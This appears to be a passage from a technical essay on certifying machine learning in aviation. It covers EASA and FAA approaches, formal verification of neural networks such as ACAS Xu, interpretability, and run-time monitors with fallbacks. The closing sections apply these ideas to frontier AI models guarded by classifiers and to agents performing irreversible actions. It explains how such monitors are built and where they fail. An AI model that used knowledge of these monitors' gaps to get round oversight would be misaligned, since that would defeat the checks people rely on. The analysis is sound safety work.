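EASA also grades AI systems from Level 0 to Level 3, according to how much authority passes from the person to the machine. These levels are easy to confuse with levels A to E, which depend on the severity of the worst failure. EASA described the four main levels in its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, and mefby gives the subdivisions in the proposed Issue 3. The examples in this table are invented.

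| AI level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts sensor recordings |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2A | Acts to help a person reach their goal, and the person can override it | Flies to the airport the pilot chose |
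| 2B | Shares a goal and the work with a person, who can override it | Replans the route around a storm with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person at a distance can step in when alerted | Flies a cargo drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Flies a cargo drone unsupervised |

A system can be high on one scale and low on the other. A network that controls cabin lighting without human involvement would be at AI Level 3B, but at design assurance level E if its failure had no safety effect. The runway outline is only at AI Level 1A, but if crews relied on it in poor visibility, a false outline could be hazardous. The network would then need level B, which is above the cap.

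For AI Level 3, Issue 3 proposes two ways to meet the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. In one, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In the other, an independent system imitates a human supervisor. The second is a very loose interpretation of human oversight, since the overseer is also a machine.

### The European rules in preparation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, affects EASA's binding rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Under the amendment, the EU must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet these requirements through aviation rules. The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

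EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* split the work into a general framework and changes to the rules for particular areas, such as aircraft design, pilot licensing and air traffic control. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains the general framework for systems at AI Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars safety-related systems from learning in service. EASA did not name the highest level allowed, but the limit is probably the existing ban on level A and B items, because the terms of reference base the rules on Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper.

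Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had yet to respond to them or publish the second proposal, which will apply the framework to each area. An earlier survey, *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024), gave the end of 2027 as the planned date for the rulemaking task. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about ED-324, the delayed industry standard, was whether it would be ready in time to support the new rules.

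### General-purpose AI and language models

According to mefby, the proposed Issue 3 covers only artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any task, as beyond "what can presently be certified". The paper does include large language models, mefby reports, and cautiously allows for off-the-shelf ones if their criticality is strictly limited and their performance is carefully evaluated.

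These positions are compatible if the approval covers one use of a model. An airline might want a language model to summarise weather reports for pilots before a flight. Engineers could define that job, test the summaries and assess the harm from leaving out a storm warning. Approval for that job would not extend to the same model answering questions about an engine fire. The applicant, which did not train the model, may still know little about the training data that learning assurance normally depends on. Extra performance tests can make up for only some of the missing evidence, which may be why the proposal limits such models to less critical uses.

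### Credit for making flights safer

Issue 3 also proposes to consider the accidents a system might prevent. Suppose a pilot flying alone fails to notice 30 of every 100 aircraft that come dangerously close. A camera-based detector points out 24 of those 30, but its false alarms distract the pilot from 2 others that they would have seen. The pilot now misses 8 instead of 30. A conventional safety assessment examines the effects of the detector's errors, so it counts the 2 new misses but gives no credit for the 24 aircraft the detector pointed out.

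EASA calls the overall improvement a net safety benefit. As mefby describes the proposal, an applicant who demonstrates this benefit could have the required assurance level lowered by one step, for example from C to D, if a dedicated EASA board agreed. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take a system below a set minimum.

However, the benefit depends on the detector working as well in service as it did in tests, and a lower level means less evidence that it will. Issue 3 would also let applicants gather data in shadow operations, where the system runs on real flights but nobody acts on its output. Engineers could use this data to confirm the 24 by checking which aircraft the detector found and the pilot missed. Confirming the 2 would require trials in which pilots use the detector, because in shadow operations they never hear the alarms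 that might distract them.

### The American approach

The FAA began working on machine learning a few years after EASA and has relied more on individual projects than on general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets no detailed certification requirements, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It recommends starting with narrow, low-criticality functions, such as advising pilots at level D, and moving to more critical ones as experience grows. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide some of that experience.

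The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and develop it.

An applicant with a learned component agrees with the FAA on the evidence it will need, and the FAA records the agreement in a document called an issue paper. In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described the characteristics it wants applicants to set requirements for and then demonstrate. For the runway finder, these would include:

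- how closely its answers match the correct positions in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error on new images, and the statistical confidence in that figure
- how much its answer moves when the image changes slightly
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs

The list explains the FAA's main objection to ED-324, that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the finished network too little. The objection has some force, since a team can label and divide its images correctly and still produce a poor network. But measurements of the finished network depend on the data used to make them, so they would not reveal a consistent labelling error. An authority therefore has good reason to ask for both kinds of evidence.

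Bezzecchi and colleagues worry more about the cost of satisfying two authorities with different demands, and want the FAA and EASA to accept each other's findings. How to certify learned systems with confidence also remains uncertain, according to *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US government project that ran from 2021 to 2024.

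### What has been certified

No learned function appears to have been confirmed as certified on an aircraft. The closest is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. It is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* calls it Collins's "first certifiable" learned component.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. They then agreed on how Collins could show compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can certify such software. The agreement is a real advance, but producing the evidence and receiving a certificate come after it.

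The Collins function is also an unusually easy case. Its small network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing, and engineers can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for as many test cases as they like. The runway finder's team needs people to label its images because nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every image of a runway.

Several forecast dates for a first approval have passed without a confirmed certificate. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that helps pilots of small aircraft spot other traffic. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that the agency's framework would allow an AI Level 1 system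 to be certified in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

Approvals at higher AI levels could take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects none at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050.

### The argument over the caps

The committee justifies its cap at level C by the novelty of the technology, a reason that will weaken as experience grows. The limits of testing are a more lasting reason. By the 3/n rule, an applicant could support the target for a major failure condition, one failure in 100,000 flight hours, with 300,000 hours of failure-free operation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect those hours in a year of shadow operation. The same fleet would need 100 years to support the usual target for a hazardous failure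 condition, one failure in 10 million hours, and 10,000 years to support the target for a catastrophic one.

Up to level C, an applicant has a realistic chance of learning from experience that its development evidence was misleading. At levels A and B, the authority has to trust that evidence, and EASA acknowledges that some of the methods for producing it do not exist yet.

Some in the industry reject special treatment for learned software. Ford, a speaker on the Collins project quoted by Autonomy Global, argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. This is reasonable for an altitude recommendation. But at level A, aviation has never relied on observed behaviour alone, even for ordinary software. It also requires traceability, which a network's weights lack.

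The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose processing nobody can follow are unsuitable for aircraft. It also cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. If applied strictly, this position would exclude most AI Level 2 systems, which carry out actions themselves.

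The caps can also rule out safety improvements, and EASA accepts that some AI applications could make flying safer in ways that conventional methods cannot. Many of these applications would fit under the caps, but systems that take control are harder to fit. If a traffic detector stops working, for example, the pilot goes back to looking out of the window, so its loss is unlikely to be classified as worse than "major".

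Suppose a small aircraft had a system that used cameras and a neural network to land after its only pilot collapsed, at an airfield with no radio or satellite guidance. Suppose also that the system succeeded nine times in ten, and that nearly all of those flights would crash without it. The designers could use ordinary level A software to ensure that the network never took over from a healthy pilot. But once the network was steering, a wrong command near the ground would be catastrophic, so on a strict reading the network would need level A and the cap would exclude it. The reduction for net safety benefit would not help, because it is not available for failures that severe.

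## Proving properties of a trained network

Tests only sample the inputs a network could receive, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. The standard benchmark for such proofs is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu tells a drone which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3. The designers modelled encounters mathematically and used an optimisation program, rather than hand-written rules, to score each advisory in each situation.

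The result is a lookup table with seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 still leaves 120 million situations with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. Existing certified avionics can't hold that much, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

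Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table's scores, and it needed only 2.4 megabytes. Ordinary training preserved 72–74% of the table's turning advisories, and a method that penalised changes to the preferred advisory raised this to 90–94%. The network still outperformed the table on most safety and efficiency measures in simulated encounters, because it smooths out the jumps between table entries.

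A later version divides the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores each of the five advisories. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. An engineer could in principle check every entry in the table, but not every input to the networks, because they also accept the infinitely many values between entries.

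### How a verifier works

A property consists of a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. For example, if the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone, the score for clear of conflict must stay below a fixed bound. In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The verifier searches for an input in the range whose output breaks the condition. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for the whole range.

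The search is difficult because each of the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs) can be on or off. A unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs unless that sum is negative, in which case the unit is off and outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods can solve quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

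A good verifier avoids most of them. Take an invented network whose only input is the distance d to the intruder, in kilometres:

- **First unit:** max(0, d − 8)
- **Second unit:** max(0, 9 − d)
- **Score for clear of conflict:** the sum of the two

The engineer wants to prove that the score stays below 4 whenever d is between 6 and 10.

1. The verifier first bounds each unit separately. The first can output at most 2 (when d is 10), and the second at most 3 (when d is 6). The score is therefore at most 5, which doesn't prove the property. This bound is too pessimistic because d cannot be 6 and 10 at the same time.
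2. The verifier then splits the problem on the first unit. If that unit is on, d is between 8 and 10. The second unit can then output at most 1, so the score is at most 2 + 1 = 3.
3. If the first unit is off, d is between 6 and 8. Only the second unit contributes, so the score is again at most 3.

The property holds for every distance in the range. The two units have four combinations, but the verifier needed only one split.

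If the engineer instead requires a score below 2.5, the property fails. When d is between 6 and 8, the score is exactly 9 − d, which is above 2.5 for any d under 6.5. The verifier might report d = 6.2, where the score is 2.8. A tester would probably find this violation by trying the end of the range, but a network with five inputs and 300 units has no such obvious place to test.

### What Reluplex proved

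*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that could handle the ACAS Xu networks. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 or 20 hidden units. Reluplex starts with trial values that may violate some of the network's equations, and it repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

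Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Seven of them were:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a bound | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
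| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The other three properties each concerned one network, and all three held. Altogether Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and ran out of time on five questions.

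The last violation in the table was a real fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to copy, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable because the engineers had specified a property they did not need. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may give the "clear of conflict" advisory the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

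These proofs have two limits. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct answer. The proofs cover only the advisories, and proving that a drone avoids collisions by following them would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

### Progress since 2017

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank thirteen in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

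The 2026 competition included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all of them, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Given the time limit, each tool needed at most six hours in total. These networks are no longer a serious challenge, though better hardware accounts for some of the improvement over Reluplex's ten days.

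Verifiers can also handle some other networks intended for aviation. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical component will last. One kind of property requires the estimate to move the right way when the readings shift in a consistent direction. Seven tools solved all 62 verification problems for these networks.

Image networks are harder to verify. Developers can train them in ways that make verification easier, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 57% of the photographs correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 35% of the photographs that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same photographs correctly, but without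 any such proof.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they may miss a false proof if no other tool finds a violation.

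The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An aviation authority would want more than a good competition result. An applicant that relied on a verifier to replace other checks on level A software would normally have to qualify the verifier at TQL-4. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. The applicant could then qualify that program, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

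### The size of a frontier model

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the weights and other numbers set by training. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some questions about that network allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed in one case.

A network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. Language models are transformers, which contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The competition's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the researchers who proposed them made them small enough that verifiers might be able to handle them.

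Work on language models has reached GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking the model's predicted next token, a word or part of a word, when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 54% of the samples when it multiplied its estimated error by a safety factor of 1.5. Some certificates were wrong, so the researchers raised the factor to 2, which eliminated the errors they had found but lowered the certified share to 40%. They chose the factor by experiment, so these certificates are weaker than a proof.

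A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2. A useful property would also have to cover far more than small changes to a few prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts, and frontier models accept prompts of many thousands of tokens. They also write one token at a time, adding each to the input for the next, so a proof about a 1,000-token answer has to follow the network through 1,000 connected steps.

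Verifiers will probably continue to improve, but Katz and colleagues showed that verification is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks, so no known method avoids an exponential increase in work in the worst cases. A frontier model may not be a worst case, but faster computers alone won't necessarily make it verifiable.

### Writing down the property

A verifier also needs the property written as a condition on numbers. This is fairly easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs have physical meanings, so "the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a range of distances and angles. It is much harder for the runway finder, whose inputs are only pixels, so researchers usually prove robustness around a particular labelled image instead. Such a proof doesn't cover a runway that looks different from all the labelled ones.

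For a frontier model, the requirement might be "do not help cause serious harm". The verifier would need a definition that covers every harmful answer, but an answer can't be judged harmful from its words alone. A list of weaknesses in a company's software may help the company fix them or help a thief break in. A user can also divide a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. Harm depends on the user's intentions and on later events, which are not variables in the network.

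One way around this is to let a second network, a classifier trained on labelled examples, decide what counts as harmful. Ladner and colleagues include a small version called safeNLP in the competition. One of its two networks was trained on a dataset about harmful advice from medical chatbots. The researchers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each into a point with 30 coordinates. They drew the smallest box that contained all these points. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, gives the right label everywhere in the box.

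A successful proof shows that the classifier is consistent inside that box. It doesn't cover rewordings outside the box or show whether people labelled the original sentence correctly. If a developer proved that a frontier model never gave an answer that such a classifier rated as harmful, the model could still give harmful answers that the classifier missed.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, apply an aviation framework that separates correctness from intent, where intent means that the system's definition captures what people want. A verifier can establish correctness, but the paper lists validating the intent of learned systems among the open research questions, even for aircraft equipment, which has a much narrower purpose than a frontier model.

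Developers can still state some useful properties precisely, such as "an AI agent must never transfer money without a person's approval." But a few lines of ordinary software between the model and the bank can enforce that rule, so there is little reason to prove that the network follows it.

### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to build AI systems around proofs from the start. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

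- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This approach could avoid much of the size problem because it may not require proving anything about a frontier model's weights. The model could propose a plan or program with a proof, and a much smaller checker could reject it if the proof failed. Software teams already do something similar when they use a language model to annotate a program and a separate prover to check the annotations.

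The approach is most convincing where the specification comes from engineering. In one set of competition questions, networks predict how to operate a power grid, and the properties limit how far a prediction may violate engineering constraints, such as keeping power balanced at each point and each line within its capacity. The best tool in 2026 settled 68 of the 69 questions, so a guaranteed-safe system for running a power grid seems a reasonable long-term goal.

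For general advice, the world model would have to predict what a reader will do with an answer, and no validated model of human behaviour comes close to doing so. A proof's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its world model. A flawless proof based on Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions would not have prevented the 737 MAX accidents.

Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact as long as it overestimates every danger, because any plan that passes would then still be safe. But a model that cautious about how people might misuse chemistry advice would rule out most chemistry advice. Developers could instead limit the system to fields with good models. It might still be very valuable, but it would no longer be a general-purpose assistant. The 2024 proposal sets out a research programme and does not demonstrate a general-purpose system with such a guarantee.

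### Looking for causes inside the model

Interpretability research addresses the missing traceability more directly by trying to find which parts of a network cause a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

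This is much better evidence than a map of influential pixels, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed as predicted. It resembles a trace from a behaviour to the part of the program responsible for it. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation applied to one prompt.

Traceability in DO-178C also runs from every line of code up to a requirement. To do the same for a frontier model, researchers would have to account for all of its internal workings, including those that no test prompt activates. An incomplete explanation can still expose a fault, such as a runway finder's reliance on hangars, but it can't rule out others.

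Interpretability can also help with proofs. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list, which quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer. Understanding how the model compares the numbers made much shorter proofs possible, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

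But even these tiny models contained small irregularities that the explanation didn't cover. A short proof has to assume that all of them push the answer in the wrong direction. These errors build up through the network, which the researchers identified as a main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

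## Monitors and fallbacks around an untrusted component

Most neural networks cannot yet meet level A or B by testing, by proof or by tracing their weights to requirements. An aircraft can still use such a network if simpler equipment, built to the required level, takes over before the network does harm. Engineers call this run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems.

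Some US Air Force F-16s already use a version of this design without a neural network. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. An automatic system monitors the aircraft's height and path, takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent, and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain.

### The simplex architecture

The usual layout is the simplex architecture, in which a simple, proven controller protects a complicated one. The name dates from 1998, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, an account of how a committee revised the standard for such systems. The standards body ASTM International published the revision as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is mainly for drones, though it may also suit parts of a crewed aircraft. The system works like this:

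1. An input manager checks the incoming data and rejects readings that are out of range or inconsistent with one another.
2. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, the output of the untrusted component, or both, with a threshold.
3. If either crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, a simple program that keeps the aircraft safe.
4. A switch passes on the recovery function's commands and blocks those of the untrusted component.
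5. The monitor may hand control back when the component behaves acceptably again.

The untrusted component can be a neural network or a commercial product whose maker never followed DO-178C. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function need the design assurance level that the component's job would otherwise require. This also makes it easier to improve the network after approval, because the safety argument depends mainly on the parts around it. But ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed component.

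The designer must also work out where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble, and D_RF is the set in which some recovery function can deal with it, the system is protected only in the overlap:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

For example, a monitor that relies on satellite positions may not work beside a tall terminal, and a fallback that relies on braking may not work on ice. Together they protect the system only on dry surfaces with a clear view of the sky, and the standard prohibits using it anywhere else.

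### How early the switch must happen

ASTM distinguishes the bound, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, where the fallback takes over. The threshold has to come early enough to allow for every delay between the first sign of trouble and the end of the recovery.

Suppose the invented airliner has a network that uses a camera to steer it along the runway centreline after landing. The bound, which like the other figures here is invented, is 12 metres from the centreline. The aircraft is rolling at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, when the network makes a mistake and it starts to drift 1 metre sideways for every 5 metres it travels. A monitor uses satellite and inertial sensors to check the aircraft's position once a second. Its fallback holds the nosewheel straight and brakes to a stop.

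| Allowance | Longest time | Sideways distance |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the measured position | – | 1 m |
| Wait for the next check | 1 s | 2 m |
| Switching over and applying the brakes | 0.5 s | 1 m |
| Braking to a stop | 4 s | 4 m |
| **Total** | **5.5 s** | **8 m** |

The threshold can therefore be no more than 4 metres from the centreline, and braking must begin within 1.5 seconds of the aircraft crossing it. A lower threshold would add safety margin but cause more false alarms, each of which stops an airliner on a runway where another may be about to land.

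At 15 metres per second, just under the 30-knot taxi limit in EASA's description of an experimental Boeing taxi system, the total rises to 14.5 metres. No threshold would work at that speed, because the aircraft could cross the bound even if the fallback took over at the centreline. Checking five times a second would reduce the total only to 12.1 metres. The designers have to limit the speed, find a better fallback or detect the drift sooner, for example from the aircraft's heading.

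Each part's level depends on what happens when it fails. For example, safety engineers might class running off the runway as hazardous, which calls for level B, and an unnecessary stop as major.

| Element | Level |
|---|---|
| Network and its image processing | C |
| Input manager | B |
| Position monitor | B |
| Switch | B |
| Braking fallback | B |

The network can be at level C because, while the other parts work, the worst it can cause is an unnecessary stop. If the monitor used images that the network's software had cropped, that software would also need level B. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* adds that the applicant must show no failure of the learned component can disable the monitor.

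### Trials on taxiing and collision avoidance

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a similar taxiing system built by Collins Aerospace. It has three ways of estimating the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network: satellite velocity, conventional image processing and inertial measurements. It can order the aircraft to slow down before it orders a stop. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. When Collins tested the system at four in the afternoon with a deliberately bad network, trained only on morning images, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

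In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, NASA researchers He and Schumann studied the same kind of failure in a flight simulator. They counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (about 12 metres) of the centreline. Their network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It did well around noon but effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. The researchers therefore gave the monitor a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.

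Another of He and Schumann's rules raises an alarm if the aircraft is already near the right edge and keeps pointing right for more than ten seconds. That delay may suit their slow-moving aircraft, but the invented airliner would drift 20 metres in that time. They don't measure how many failures their monitor prevents, so their study is better evidence that the network needs a monitor than that this monitor is good enough.

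*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) reports a larger trial of a learned system that plans a route around another aircraft. The system avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. The paper concludes that a 2% failure rate was too high for the system to work alone and that it needed a safety layer.

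In most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. A fallback that took over at that point would probably have failed too, so the safety layer would have to act earlier. The system also flew on a Cessna Caravan in 2021, but the paper gives no results from that flight.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later project in which Collins put a conventional backup planner beside a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Collins's software predicts where each plan would take the aircraft and selects one. The demonstrations included an intentionally defective network. Separately, a verifier found that the Boeing network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance, a fault that a backup planner could compensate for.

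### The conditions the method depends on

Run-time assurance works only if engineers can describe the unsafe states in terms the monitor can measure, as with the 12 metres on the runway. The monitor must also be simpler than the component it watches, or it will be just as hard to assure. Cofer questioned whether engineers, even for aircraft, can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

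A safe fallback must be available whenever the monitor triggers it. This is easy in EASA's landing-guidance example, because the system switches off its output when its uncertainty is too high and the pilots carry on without it. A drone with no pilot needs a more active fallback. The German Aerospace Center designed a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, to avoid flying over populated areas.

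Engineers can sometimes check the fallback during operation instead of proving it safe in advance, as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows. The system accepts a new command only if it has a backup plan that would still be safe afterwards. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed. The paper applies this method to simulated groups of F-16s and proves that it prevents collisions even when the neural networks controlling them sometimes give unsafe commands.

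Finally, the component and its monitor must not fail together. The usual defence is to design them differently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reports the best-known test of that defence. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests, then compared the accepted versions' answers on a million random inputs with those of a separate reference program.

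Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One shared mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers.

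The programs were student work on one problem, so the tenfold difference is not a general rule. They also all did the same job, while the airliner's monitor does a different job from the network and uses different sensors. A shadow on the runway can't affect a satellite receiver, but if the monitor were a second camera network trained on similar images, the shadow might well cause errors in both.

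### A frontier model behind classifiers and reviewers

Developers of frontier models often use a similar layout. The monitor is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. If it detects something harmful, the system falls back to refusing, and a person may review the case.

Refusal is often a better fallback than anything available to an aircraft, which can't stop in the air. Refusing needs no complicated software and usually leaves the user no worse off than before they asked. Timing is also easier if the system holds back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it, because a slow check only makes the user wait. If the system displays the answer word by word, the classifier has to act before the harmful part appears, much as the taxi monitor has to act before the aircraft crosses the bound.

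Refusing can be unsafe, though. Someone who asks what to do after swallowing too many tablets needs help, so a fixed message with an emergency number would be a better fallback than a bare refusal.

The harder case is an agent, a model that carries out a series of actions with other software. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database and deleting each original after copying it. If a classifier stops it after 40,000, neither database is complete, and the company may be unable to serve its customers. The safe version of this task keeps every original until someone has checked the new database, so the agent can safely stop at any point.

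Mehmood and colleagues have a rule that would be useful here, which is to allow an action only if there will still be a safe way to stop afterwards. A payment or an email may be impossible to undo, so the check has to come before the action. Ordinary software can enforce this if the developer knows which actions are irreversible, but an agent with broad access to other systems may find irreversible actions that nobody listed.

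Checking each action separately isn't enough either. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most safety checks for autonomous cars concentrate on individual manoeuvres, such as avoiding a collision, and don't establish whether the car can still complete its journey. An AI agent could likewise spend most of a budget on reasonable purchases and leave too little for the one essential item.

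Unsafe states are easy to describe when the limit concerns an action, such as changing a file outside one folder. Ordinary software can enforce that limit, and engineers could develop the software to a high assurance level. Judging whether a request is harmful is much harder, because the answer may depend on the user's intentions. If the text doesn't reveal them, neither a classifier nor a reviewer who sees the same text can tell whether the request is harmful.

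For such judgements, the monitor is also not simple in the sense aviation requires. A classifier may be far smaller than the frontier model, but nobody can trace its weights to requirements either. It can still prevent a great deal of harm, and its developer can measure how much. But the aircraft network could be at level C because its monitor was at level B, and a classifier has no comparable assurance.

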